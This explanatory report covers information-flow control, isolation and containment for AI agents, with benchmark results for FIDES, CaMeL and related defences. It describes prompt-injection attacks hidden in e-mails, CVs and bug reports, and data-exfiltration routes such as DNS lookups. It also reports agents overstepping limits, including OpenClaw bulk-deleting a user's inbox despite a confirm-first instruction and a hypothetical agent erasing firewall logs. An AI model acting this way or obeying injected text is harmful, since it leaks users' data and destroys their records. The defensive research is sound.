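FIDES, an agent design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, slows this accumulation by keeping some data out of the context. When a tool returns data whose label would make the context more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without seeing the contents. For example, if a user asks the agent to send the latest three e-mails as a Slack message, the model can call the e-mail tool and then pass the name of the variable holding the result to the Slack tool. An instruction hidden in one of the e-mails never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

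This isn't enough if the user wants a summary, because something has to read the e-mails to write it. FIDES therefore has a quarantined model, which can read the variables but can't use tools. It writes the summary into another variable. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this division of work in 2023. A malicious e-mail can still make the summary wrong or empty, but it can't make the quarantined model send anything.

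Sometimes the planning model needs some information about the hidden data. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if an e-mail contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and pass only that answer to the planning model. The answer carries at most one bit of information, so it can't contain an attacker's instructions. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model then puts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool.

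The label can record the type of answer, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. Each such answer declassifies only a little information, but twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to identify a salary to the nearest pound. A policy should also limit how many of these answers an agent can obtain about the same data.

### How many tasks FIDES completed

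Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 goals that an attacker pursues through prompt injections. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when they were not under attack, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the number of successful attacks in a separate test.

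| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Variables only, policy checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

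Under the same policy checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, averaged over the four applications. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, the advantage grew to 16 points. Hiding data therefore lets the agent complete some tasks that label accumulation would otherwise block.

A company deciding whether to adopt the system would probably compare it with an agent with no defence, and on that comparison the average falls from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables. But some tasks conflict with the policies no matter how good the model is. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the data contains. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy is meant to prevent.

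The zeros in the last column exclude some attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful. Its own scoring counted three against FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded them. In some, the benchmark had counted an attack even though the policy blocked the tool call. In others, the attack only changed some text, or the policy permitted the action. Excluding these cases is reasonable for measuring whether the policies held, but a user may still care that an attacker changed the text of a message.

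The way the tests labelled data also favoured FIDES. AgentDojo has no security labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The researchers also hid data only to protect integrity, not confidentiality, and left out the restricted answers because most tasks didn't need them. The results are therefore strong evidence that correct labels can stop prompt injection, but weaker evidence about cases like Marco's, where nobody is attacking.

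### CaMeL and plans made in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), sets more of the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the values against policies before each tool call. As in FIDES, a quarantined model without tools extracts facts from e-mails and documents.

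An e-mail can't add a step to a program that already exists, but it can supply a false value, such as the wrong address, so the policies have to check where each value came from. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The CaMeL and FIDES studies used different models and policies, so CaMeL's much better figures don't show that its design is better.

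A plan made in advance also works less well when a task takes an unexpected turn. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is buying a shirt when the shop asks for a verification code, which the agent has to find in the user's e-mail. The inbox also contains a malicious message with instructions to buy another product. A program with no step for entering the code gets stuck at the checkout. An agent that revises its plan can continue, but it has to read the inbox without obeying that message.

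### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their basic design can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent makes the same tool calls, changing the secrets can't change what outsiders see. More formally, suppose two sets of data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, contain the same public information but different secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of a sequence of tool calls. Then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also contain the same public information.

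The guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders learn from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose a manager has prepared a public notice and tells an agent to publish it only if a confidential memo approves closing an office. The notice contains no text from the memo, but its publication reveals the decision. A stricter property, non-interference, would cover this too. To enforce it, the system would have to block nearly every publicly visible action after the agent reads something confidential, which would make most agents useless. The guarantee also doesn't cover clues such as how long a task takes.

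The guarantee also does not make the agent's decisions correct. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model saw only amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This counted as a success on the benchmark, and the agent broke no policy, but the same reasoning could lock someone out after an ordinary rent payment.

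### Microsoft's experimental support

Microsoft has since added information-flow control to two developer products. One is GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command-line window. If users turn on an experimental option, the agent keeps a label for its context and updates that label whenever a tool returns data.

So far, Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools that work with GitHub, and not for servers from other providers. A tool that isn't covered could let data in without a label or out without a check, so a company can't rely on the option to protect everything the agent can reach.

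The other product is Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Much like FIDES, its security module can automatically place untrusted data in variables and provide a quarantined model. Developers choose whether a policy violation blocks the call or sends it to a person for approval.

Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to tools that lack them. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. They also have to repeat some of this work when the tool changes. The gateway could save effort by using the descriptions that come with many tools, such as "read-only", but these may be wrong or out of date.

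Labels also have to stay attached to data as it moves between programs. Microsoft sends them as extra information in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Programs that don't recognise the labels can still exchange the data, which makes the system easier to introduce. However, data that passes through one of these programs may lose its labels.

### Flow rules inside a database

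Software can trace data much more precisely through a database than through a language model. A database follows explicit commands, so software can work out which rows contributed to each result. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) uses this tracing to enforce rules on how agents may combine and release records.

DAPLab illustrates the method with an agent that prepares tax returns by reading a table of receipts and filling in a table of business expenses. US tax law generally allows a business to deduct only 50% of the cost of a meal. Blocking access to meal receipts would not work, because the agent has to read them to claim the deductible half. A simple limit on the expenses table would not work either, because only the receipts table shows which expenses are meals.

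A flow rule can refer to both tables. It names the source (receipts), the destination (expenses) and the condition that either the receipt is not for a meal or the deduction is at most 50%. When the agent submits a command, software rewrites it so that the database checks the condition as it runs the command and leaves out any expense that breaks the rule. Another rule requires every expense to come from an actual receipt, which stops the agent from inventing expenses.

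Keeping a full record of which rows contributed to a result can make a query hundreds of times slower. The rewritten commands avoid this by computing only what the rule needs. In one test, a query that would have taken 100 milliseconds took 100.11.

DAPLab also asked two leading models to check the meal rule on ten queries per setting, with half the queries breaking the rule. Their accuracy was at most 50%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 got its score by rejecting every query. The test was small, and the developers of the competing method ran it, but it supports using ordinary code for a rule that code can express exactly.

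The database method examines one query at a time. Suppose a rule allows totals only if they combine receipts from at least two people. An agent could request the total for Ana, Ben and Chloe ($900) and then the total for Ana and Ben ($600). Both queries follow the rule, but together they reveal that Chloe spent $300. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes the general problem of a sequence of queries that breaks a policy although no single query does. The agent might also copy receipts into a temporary table and query that table, which the original rule does not cover.

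Summers and colleagues extend the method from databases to an agent's other tools. Their software records each tool's inputs and outputs as table rows and checks flow rules before each call. When a call breaks a rule, the software sends the agent an explanation and a list of permitted sources. The agent then has to write a database command that takes the new values from those sources. For example, if a user asks to buy the same shirt again, the agent has to copy the product number from the order history, so an advertisement can't supply it.

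Across four benchmarks, this cut attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. It also raised the share of completed tasks by up to 12.7%, probably because the explanations helped the agent recover from mistakes. However, the researchers wrote some examples and then used a model to help generate rules for individual tasks, whereas an office agent has to handle requests that nobody has written a rule for.

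Some of these rules also check for specific values but don't account for every way a model could rephrase them. One rule for medical records searches the agent's answer for another patient's social security number. It would probably miss the number if the agent wrote the digits as words.

### Measuring how much an input matters

Another way to reduce label accumulation is to estimate which parts of the input influenced the output. If Priya's e-mail had no effect on the reply to Marco, the system could perhaps ignore the e-mail's label. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this influence.

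A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. GIF estimates how much the model's prediction of the next token would change if the numbers for one passage changed slightly in random directions. Let τ be the size (variance) of the random changes, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how sensitive the prediction is in each independent direction. The score for the passage is

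½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …].

A passage that hardly affects the prediction has λ values near zero, so its score is close to zero. In one example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to a recruitment agent to recommend them at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the company's hiring criteria and 16 for the remaining text. This suggests that the instruction, rather than the criteria, determined the recommendation.

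Štorek and colleagues prove that the score does not understate the true flow of information, apart from an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. The proof therefore covers only tiny changes to the numbers, not large ones such as replacing "approved" with "rejected" in a memo. A low score also doesn't mean that a leak is harmless, since a single bit can reveal whether someone is pregnant.

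The researchers tested GIF on agents that used six models with publicly available weights. They measured how well it separated runs that broke a policy from runs that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Using the 50 highest-scoring tokens in each run, GIF averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt-injection benchmarks but only 0.75 on a benchmark for leaks of private data. The test relied on the benchmarks' labels for malicious or private text, which an operator wouldn't have.

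GIF could select the most influential passages for a second model, which decides whether to allow the action. On the prompt-injection benchmarks, this helped a small, cheap model match GPT-5.5. But the decision again depends on a model's judgement, so it lacks the certainty of a label check. GIF is more useful for choosing which actions to review than for removing labels automatically.

### Releasing data on purpose

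Every useful system has to release some restricted data. Alex may decide that Marco can have the sales figures after all, or a hospital may publish an average computed from confidential records. The difficulty is making sure the right person has authorised the release and understands what it includes.

Microsoft's example policy for posting a message in Teams, its workplace chat service, can let confidential data reach people who aren't allowed to read it. If no untrusted data has entered the agent's context, the policy allows the message without checking who is in the channel. Otherwise, it checks whether every member may read the content and, if not, asks the user to approve the message. An attacker therefore can't trigger a release without the user's approval, a property called robust declassification.

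But the rule also assumes that an agent working only from trusted data releases information intentionally. If an e-mail tool used the same rule and a company marked all internal e-mail as trusted, the agent could send Priya's figures to Marco without anyone's approval. Under a safer rule, the tool would check the recipients every time and let a trusted user approve exceptions.

Other releases depend on software that can make mistakes. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector finds nothing suspicious. If the detector misses an attack, every later check treats the attacker's text as trusted. Relying on a detector this way can be practical for low-risk actions but is a poor basis for approving a bank transfer.

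Asking a person avoids some of these errors, but people get used to clicking "approve". Suppose an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in 400 would cause a leak. The user would see a harmful request about once every ten working days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Microsoft says constant approvals make people less vigilant, although it gives no measurements. Information-flow control can reduce the number of requests and make each one more specific. For example, a user can judge "This message would reveal Priya's figures to Marco" more easily than "Allow the agent to send an e-mail?"

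### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can reveal information, as Copilot's answer about "Project Bunny" did when it confirmed that a restricted e-mail existed. Suppose Marco asks Alex's agent whether sales rose and whether the office is open on Friday. If the agent answers only the question about the office, Marco can guess that it has seen the sales figures.

More precise labels can make blocked messages reveal more. When a system blocks almost everything, an outsider learns very little from a block. If it blocks a message only when confidential data has influenced it, the outsider can infer that influence from each block and learn more by varying the question. The agent could give outsiders the same reply whenever it can't answer, whether the information is missing or forbidden. The system should send the real explanation only to the user who needs it to fix the problem.

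### Wrong labels and closed agents

None of these methods can correct a label that was wrong from the start. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an e-mail from its sender and recipients, but Priya may have shared the figures with others by phone, or sent them to a mailing list whose members have since changed. Microsoft's GitHub tools label everything in a private repository as trusted, but an employee may have pasted in a stranger's bug report, and any attack in that report would also be labeled as trusted.

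When data has no label, the system can fail closed by treating it as both confidential and untrusted, but labels then accumulate faster and the agent requests approval more often. Treating the data as public and trusted keeps the agent useful but leaves a gap in protection wherever someone forgot a label. A company could start with the strict setting for personnel and legal files and a looser one for its published documents. It would also have to test that the software obeys the labels, since the Copilot fault of early 2026 affected e-mails that were labelled correctly.

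FIDES runs its checks outside the model, so an operator can use it without access to the model's internals. Its tests used GPT-4o, a commercial model. But the operator has to control the software that gives the model its input and carries out its tool calls. If a vendor sells a complete agent that searches, stores information and sends messages on the vendor's servers, the customer may have nowhere to attach labels or insert checks.

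GIF needs access to a model's internals, although a small open model may work as a stand-in for a closed one. In one test, using a stand-in about 200 times smaller than the agent's model changed a combined measure of detection accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. But the agent's model was also open, and the test covered prompt injection, not leaks of private data, so it is uncertain whether a stand-in would detect that a closed model had used Priya's figures.

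## Isolated machines and improvised containment

Customers often can't add label checks to an AI agent sold as a finished product, but they may be able to choose the computer, network and accounts it uses. Isolation limits what the agent can reach and where it can send data, regardless of how the model behaves. Large organisations may design and test such limits, but many households and small firms rely on improvised containment, meaning limits that users or staff put together themselves without a designed or tested mechanism, such as tape over a lens or a memo banning an app.

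### What each kind of isolation lets through

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. Data enters or leaves only if someone carries it or the operator builds a special transfer channel. The AI model has to run within the isolated system too, so the operator needs enough hardware to run it and can't use a model that exists only on a vendor's servers.

A restricted outbound network lets a machine connect only to approved destinations. A firewall checks each destination against a list and blocks any that are not on it. This suits an agent that relies on a cloud model, since the list may need little more than the model provider's address.

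A container uses features of the operating system to show a program only some of the computer's files and processes. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Both mainly protect the computer they run on. Unless the operator also restricts the network, an agent inside either one can usually contact any website.

| Isolation | What can enter | What can leave | Typical gap |
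|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Files that staff bring in | Files that staff take out, and whatever people remember | Infected removable drives |
| Restricted outbound network | Replies from approved services, including any hostile text in them | Anything the agent sends to an approved service | An approved service where anyone can post |
| Virtual machine | Shared folders and network traffic | Anything the network allows | Real passwords stored inside it |
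| Container | Shared folders and network traffic | Anything the network allows | The same, plus flaws in the shared operating system |

Containers share the kernel, or core, of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let hostile code escape. Microsoft therefore advises that containers often need extra hardening or a stronger sandbox for code that could be hostile. One option is a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that has its own kernel but starts faster than a full virtual machine.

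TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw*, a guide to a popular personal agent, rates containers and virtual machines as highly isolated and a separate small computer as only moderately so. This ranking is doubtful for files on the owner's main computer, because a separate computer shares no kernel or disk with that machine. TechRadar is concerned that the separate computer holds real credentials, but a container with the same credentials has the same problem.

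A list of approved destinations doesn't control what the agent sends to them. If the list includes a code-sharing site, the agent can post private code there in a public comment. Data can also leak through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. An attacker who owns a domain can trick the agent into looking up a name that begins with stolen text. The directory passes the whole name to the attacker's server, even if the agent never connects to the attacker's website. One lookup can carry about 140 bytes, so a 10-kilobyte contract would take about 70 lookups. To prevent this, the network has to refuse lookups for unapproved names as well as connections to them.

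### A model on a classified network

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had set up OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no connection to the internet. About 10,000 people could in principle use it. The model could read files but did not learn from them, so secrets in one analyst's questions could not reach another analyst through training. A newer model on such a network would need much the same arrangements.

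The air gap protects well against prompt injection. Intelligence agencies collect documents from hostile sources, and some of those documents may contain instructions for an AI model. Such a document could still make a summary wrong, but the model has no connection it could use to send secrets to the document's author. The gap does not separate the 10,000 users from one another, so the service still needs permissions that control which files the model can use to answer each person's questions.

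Isolated machines still need updates, which staff can carry in on a portable drive, since a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. In a typical transfer, the supplier adds a cryptographic signature to the file, and staff scan the file on a separate computer, check the signature and install the update. The signature shows that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since, but an intruder inside the supplier's systems could still get a malicious update signed.

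Some sites use a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. For example, an optical cable may have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Updates can then enter without giving data a way out. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived intact, so it has to send extra error-correction data or repeat the transfer.

A supplier needs error logs to fix faults, but logs from a classified network may contain analysts' questions and extracts from secret files. Staff can send out only error codes and counts, which makes faults harder to diagnose, or the supplier can send security-cleared engineers to work inside the network, which is expensive.

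Removable drives can carry malware in and stolen files out. William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that malware from an infected flash drive had spread through classified and unclassified military networks in 2008. The Pentagon banned such drives in November 2008 but allowed limited use again in early 2010. In *Jumping the air gap* (2021), the security company ESET examined 17 sets of malware built for isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives. The sample includes only discovered attacks, so other routes may be more common than it suggests. Restricting drives is still a sensible first step, and a site can reduce the risk by allowing only drives it issues itself and never reusing them on connected computers.

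### Covers, plugs and closed doors

Few homes or small offices have an air gap or a data diode. People there use whatever is at hand.

| Practice | What it stops | What it leaves open | Why people choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a lens | Pictures from that camera | Sound and all other sensors | It is cheap, and anyone can see it |
| Unplugging a device | All sensing, unless it has a battery | Recordings it has already sent | It works without any settings |
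| Turning a device to the wall | Part of the camera's view | Sound and sensors on other sides | It takes a second |
| Leaving phones and speakers outside a meeting | Sensing in the room by those devices | Laptops, watches and conference equipment | Nobody has to check each app |

Like a built-in shutter, a cover works regardless of the camera's software, and visitors can check it at a glance. It also costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on the vendor.

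Covering a robot's sensors works only if people know what to cover. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes an imaginary robot for older people with an ordinary camera, a depth camera, a thermal camera, a microphone, lidar and a radio sensor that can detect breathing through a wall. Tape over the ordinary camera would leave the other five sensors working, and software can locate a person and estimate their posture from depth or thermal images. The paper also cites a study in which people didn't realise that a robot could see behind itself. The owner of such a robot could turn it to the wall and wrongly believe it couldn't see them.

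People may also be less cautious around robots than around ordinary cameras. In an experiment that Schulz and colleagues cite, older adults did the most to protect their privacy when a camera, rather than a mobile robot, was watching them. If that holds in real homes, people will take fewer precautions around a device that can follow them from room to room.

*Webcam Covering as Planned Behavior* (2018), a study of 180 laptop users by Dominique Machuletz and colleagues, found that privacy concern did not significantly predict who covered their webcam. People's attitudes to webcam covers, the influence of those around them and their sense of control mattered more. An employer who hands out covers might therefore reach staff who would never look for a privacy setting.

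Measures that disable a useful device are harder to keep up. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Josephine Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 smart-speaker users, who also kept diaries, and 17 non-users. The users rarely used the speakers' privacy controls, which did not fit their needs well. The study was small, and speakers have changed since. Unplugging a speaker is still inconvenient, because someone who unplugs it before a private conversation has to plug it in again to set a kitchen timer, then remember to unplug it before the next private conversation.

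Working from home brings the same devices into professional meetings. In March 2020, Bloomberg reported that the London law firm Mishcon de Reya had advised staff to mute or switch off voice assistants while discussing client matters at home, and preferably to keep them away from their workspace. This is a good rule for lawyers because they can follow it without knowing what each smart speaker records. But it only works if everyone on the call follows it. If six people each remember 95% of the time, at least one forgets on about 26% of calls (1 − 0.95⁶). The rule also doesn't cover the laptop used for the call, which may be running an AI note-taker.

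### A separate computer for a personal agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and can read e-mail, run programs and send messages. By default, it can open any file that the person who installed it can open, according to The Straits Times' *Avoid using OpenClaw in mission-critical settings, giving unrestricted access*.

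Some users therefore give the agent a separate computer, which keeps it away from the files on their main computer and limits the damage if it installs something malicious. This setup is also easy to understand, and a suitable computer may cost only a few hundred dollars. But Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the technology journalist James Wilson, who thinks many people install OpenClaw on their laptops without a virtual machine, an isolated network or strict firewall rules.

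Running an AI agent on a separate computer does not protect the online accounts it can access. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini but connected it to her real inbox, which was on a mail server that the agent could reach from any computer. She had told it to "confirm before acting", yet in February 2026 it started deleting her messages in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

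Yue explained on X that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software condensed its record of the conversation to make room and lost her instruction. Dummy data is a good place to start because early mistakes are harmless, but a small sample can't reveal faults that appear only with years of real e-mail. A better test inbox would match the real one in size and include long threads, attachments and messages from strangers.

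Krebs on Security also describes what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker. Running the agent on a separate computer keeps only some private data out of its reach. Separate accounts can remove most of the rest, and limits on outbound traffic restrict external communication. Those measures work well for an agent that researches public information, but one that answers its owner's e-mail needs all three.

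In *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers advise against using the agent on an ordinary work or personal computer. They recommend that an organisation that still wants to evaluate it use a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, create accounts and data just for the agent, and restrict where it can connect.

People usually want a personal agent to handle their own e-mail and calendar. An agent with an empty mailbox is safe but not much help, so users have a strong incentive to connect their real accounts. As a compromise, they could forward selected messages to the agent's own address and share a calendar that it can read but not change. This would be less convenient, and forwarded messages could still contain prompt injections, but an attack could reach only what users had chosen to share.

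Isolation also doesn't keep data from the company that runs the model. OpenClaw usually relies on a cloud model such as Claude, and Singapore's technology regulator warns that the model's provider may receive the user's messages and any files or e-mails the agent can access. Running a model on the separate computer would avoid this, but a small machine can run only relatively small models.

A poorly configured agent can also be open to intruders. Krebs on Security reported in March that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. An intruder could use such a page to read every credential the agent held. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* later reported more than a million exposed installations, over 100,000 of them directly vulnerable to attackers running their own code. A user who makes the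 control page public to reach the agent from a phone may undo much of the benefit of running the agent on a separate computer.

Some organisations provide ready-made isolation so that employees don't have to build their own. *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments*, from the software company UiPath, describes a virtual machine that staff can set up with one command. OpenClaw runs there under an account with few privileges and can't see home directories. The machine continuously sends its logs elsewhere, so the security team has a record even if someone tampers with the machine. UiPath also delays new versions in case they contain malicious code, although this can also delay security fixes.

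United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* describes a similar service in which each user gets an isolated workspace with its own browser. Users add their own keys for outside services, so the university doesn't have to pay for and manage every account, but each key gives the workspace access to an outside service. Both descriptions come from the organisations that built the systems, so they are better evidence of how the isolation works than of how effective it is.

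### Bans by memo and requests in prompts

On 26 January 2026, Jason Grad, chief executive of the internet company Massive, told his 20 employees on Slack to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. Nobody at Massive had installed it yet, according to SoylentNews, which reposted the report. At Meta, an executive warned a team that they could lose their jobs for installing it on work laptops, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

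A memo is quick to write and doesn't require managers to understand the tool. But employees who ignore it may be hard to detect because, according to TechTarget, OpenClaw needs no administrator rights to install and produces no distinctive network traffic. Employees can also run it on a home computer and connect it to their work e-mail, so Grad was right to mention accounts as well as hardware.

Software can also be installed without an employee choosing to install it, which a memo can't prevent. Krebs on Security describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline that began with a prompt injection in the title of a bug report and ended with OpenClaw installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. One software executive told reporters that his company allows only about 15 programs on its devices and should automatically block the rest. Such a block could also stop unwanted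 software that arrives through an approved tool, provided it covers programs that other programs install.

Several companies that banned OpenClaw soon began testing it. Massive tested it on isolated cloud machines and then released a product for it. The technology company Valere let its researchers test it on an old, isolated computer. In March, China's government warned state enterprises and agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers, while a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for developing applications for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. A ban can be a reasonable way to gain time, but people who see a benefit in the tool will keep looking for a way to use it.

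Writing "do not look at this folder" in a prompt is easier still. It takes seconds, and in some products it is the user's only option. It may prevent an ordinary mistake, such as an agent opening the salaries folder while looking for a budget. But it offers little protection against prompt injection, and the software may drop the instruction during a long task, as in Yue's case. Anyone who reads the prompt also learns that the folder exists. Moving the folder somewhere the agent can't access takes a few minutes and avoids all three problems.

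### How containment wears out

Improvised limits often begin to fail when they get in the way. People make exceptions that may each be sensible, but they don't plan how to reverse them. For example, someone takes the tape off a webcam for a video call and forgets to put it back, or a user who gave an agent its own calendar connects the family calendar to avoid a double booking.

Staff turnover weakens limits that rely on memory. If a company replaces a fifth of its employees each year, then two years after it sends a memo, about 36% of its staff will have joined since (1 − 0.8²). These newcomers may see an unplugged speaker in a meeting room and plug it in, not knowing why it was unplugged. A label on the cable explaining the reason would help more than another memo.

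Software updates can cause similar problems by resetting a setting or adding a feature that is on by default. Connected apps can also gain permissions over time, which Microsoft calls "consent drift". These small risks add up quickly when nobody checks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's isolation depends on five settings, and each has a 2% chance per month of changing unnoticed. The chance that all five are still correct after a year is about 30% (0.98⁶⁰).

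OpenClaw saves instructions and settings between sessions, so an attacker who adds a malicious instruction once may influence the agent for months. Microsoft recommends reviewing this saved material and regularly rebuilding the machine, but restoring everything from a backup can bring the problem back. A backup of the agent's whole directory includes its credentials, so restoring it could bring back ones that an attacker has already stolen. Backing up only the workspace leaves out the credentials, but the workspace may still contain the attacker's instruction, so someone has to read it before restoring it.

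Sometimes operators believe a system is isolated when it never was. A user may assume that a separate account on a shared computer can't open the family's files, when the files' permissions may allow it. AI developers also disclosed in 2026 that they had misconfigured some of their test environments. Operators can run a simple check by logging in to the agent's account and trying to open a forbidden file.

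### What the security agencies recommend

CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

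For containment, the agencies recommend dividing systems so that a failure in one part doesn't spread, keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, and denying agents write access to logs. In their example, an agent that installs security patches can write almost anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. If the agent couldn't write to the logs, it could still install the patch but not erase the evidence.

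Access should grow in stages. An organisation starts with a small set of permitted actions, for example in a sandbox. It expands the agent's access and independence only as evaluations support doing so, and reduces them after a failure. An e-mail agent could first draft replies in a test mailbox, then read a real mailbox, and later send messages to colleagues. With this approach, Yue's agent might have shown its fault while it could still only read messages.

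Starting with narrow access isn't enough if nobody reviews it later. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a connected scheduling tool and uses the old approvals to reach customers' accounts. The agencies recommend checking each request as it happens and using credentials that expire when a job is complete. Expiring credentials address one of the main ways improvised containment weakens over time, because access ends unless someone renews it.

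The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including sending data out of the network (egress). The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. However, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as requests multiplied. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may have been harmless. Still, an agent that browses the web may make hundreds of connections an hour, so it would be more practical for a person to approve a list of destinations and review only the exceptions.

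The guidance is not binding and gives no thresholds for deciding when to give an agent more access. Its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with its observation that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice, this time on agents for cyber defence, which is rarely low-risk. It again recommends isolation and, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, greater autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It also mentions mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent, which should work from outside the computer running the agent.

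## Testing restrictions and settling conflicts with safety

A restriction can fail without anyone noticing, because people seldom try to reach forbidden data in ordinary use and so seldom expose a mistake that would let them succeed. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Nobody then knew how to build a large system without mistakes, so they proposed eight design principles to make mistakes rarer and less serious. Five of these principles apply directly to limits on robots and AI assistants.

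### From principles to requirements

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a permission makes the system refuse something it should allow, and a user soon complains, while a mistake in a prohibition makes it allow something it should refuse, which may go unnoticed. A robot's owner should therefore mark the rooms it may enter, so that it stays out of any room left unmarked. The same principle requires a robot to fail closed, so its video should stop if the program that blurs faces crashes.

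Complete mediation means checking every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A camera that the owner has turned off has to stay off while the robot restarts and when a technician plugs in a diagnostic cable. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval. If an owner withdraws permission for a remote session at three o'clock, the remote operator should lose the picture immediately, even if the session was due to last until four.

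*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* notes that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. To check a switch that breaks one wire, an engineer can follow the wire, but checking a mute that depends on firmware, an operating system and a cloud account requires inspecting all three.

Least privilege also applies inside a device. A navigation program may need distances but not pictures, and an update program has to replace software but doesn't need to read recordings. An assistant that schedules meetings can often work from the times people are busy, without seeing the titles of their appointments.

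The fifth principle, psychological acceptability, is that people should be able to apply the protection correctly out of habit, using controls that match what they have in mind. A household that wants nobody to listen may have to change separate settings for the wake word, voice history and cloud processing, and will probably miss one. A single control that stops all listening would suit it better.

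Software updates test all five principles. A robot should store its owner's limits separately from the software that an update replaces, and keep its sensors off if it can't read those limits after restarting. Any new function that uses a sensor should start switched off. These precautions aren't needed for sensors that are disconnected in hardware.

### How to test a restriction

A tester should first run each test with the restriction off. If the test doesn't detect sound from an unmuted microphone, finding no sound from a muted one doesn't show that the mute works.

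| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the circuit | Whether a switch cuts the sensor's power or signal | Whether other units have the same circuit |
| Recording network traffic | When, where and how much a device sends | The content of encrypted data, or what the device stores for later |
| Planting marked files | That a file's content reached an answer, log or message | That the model never read the file |
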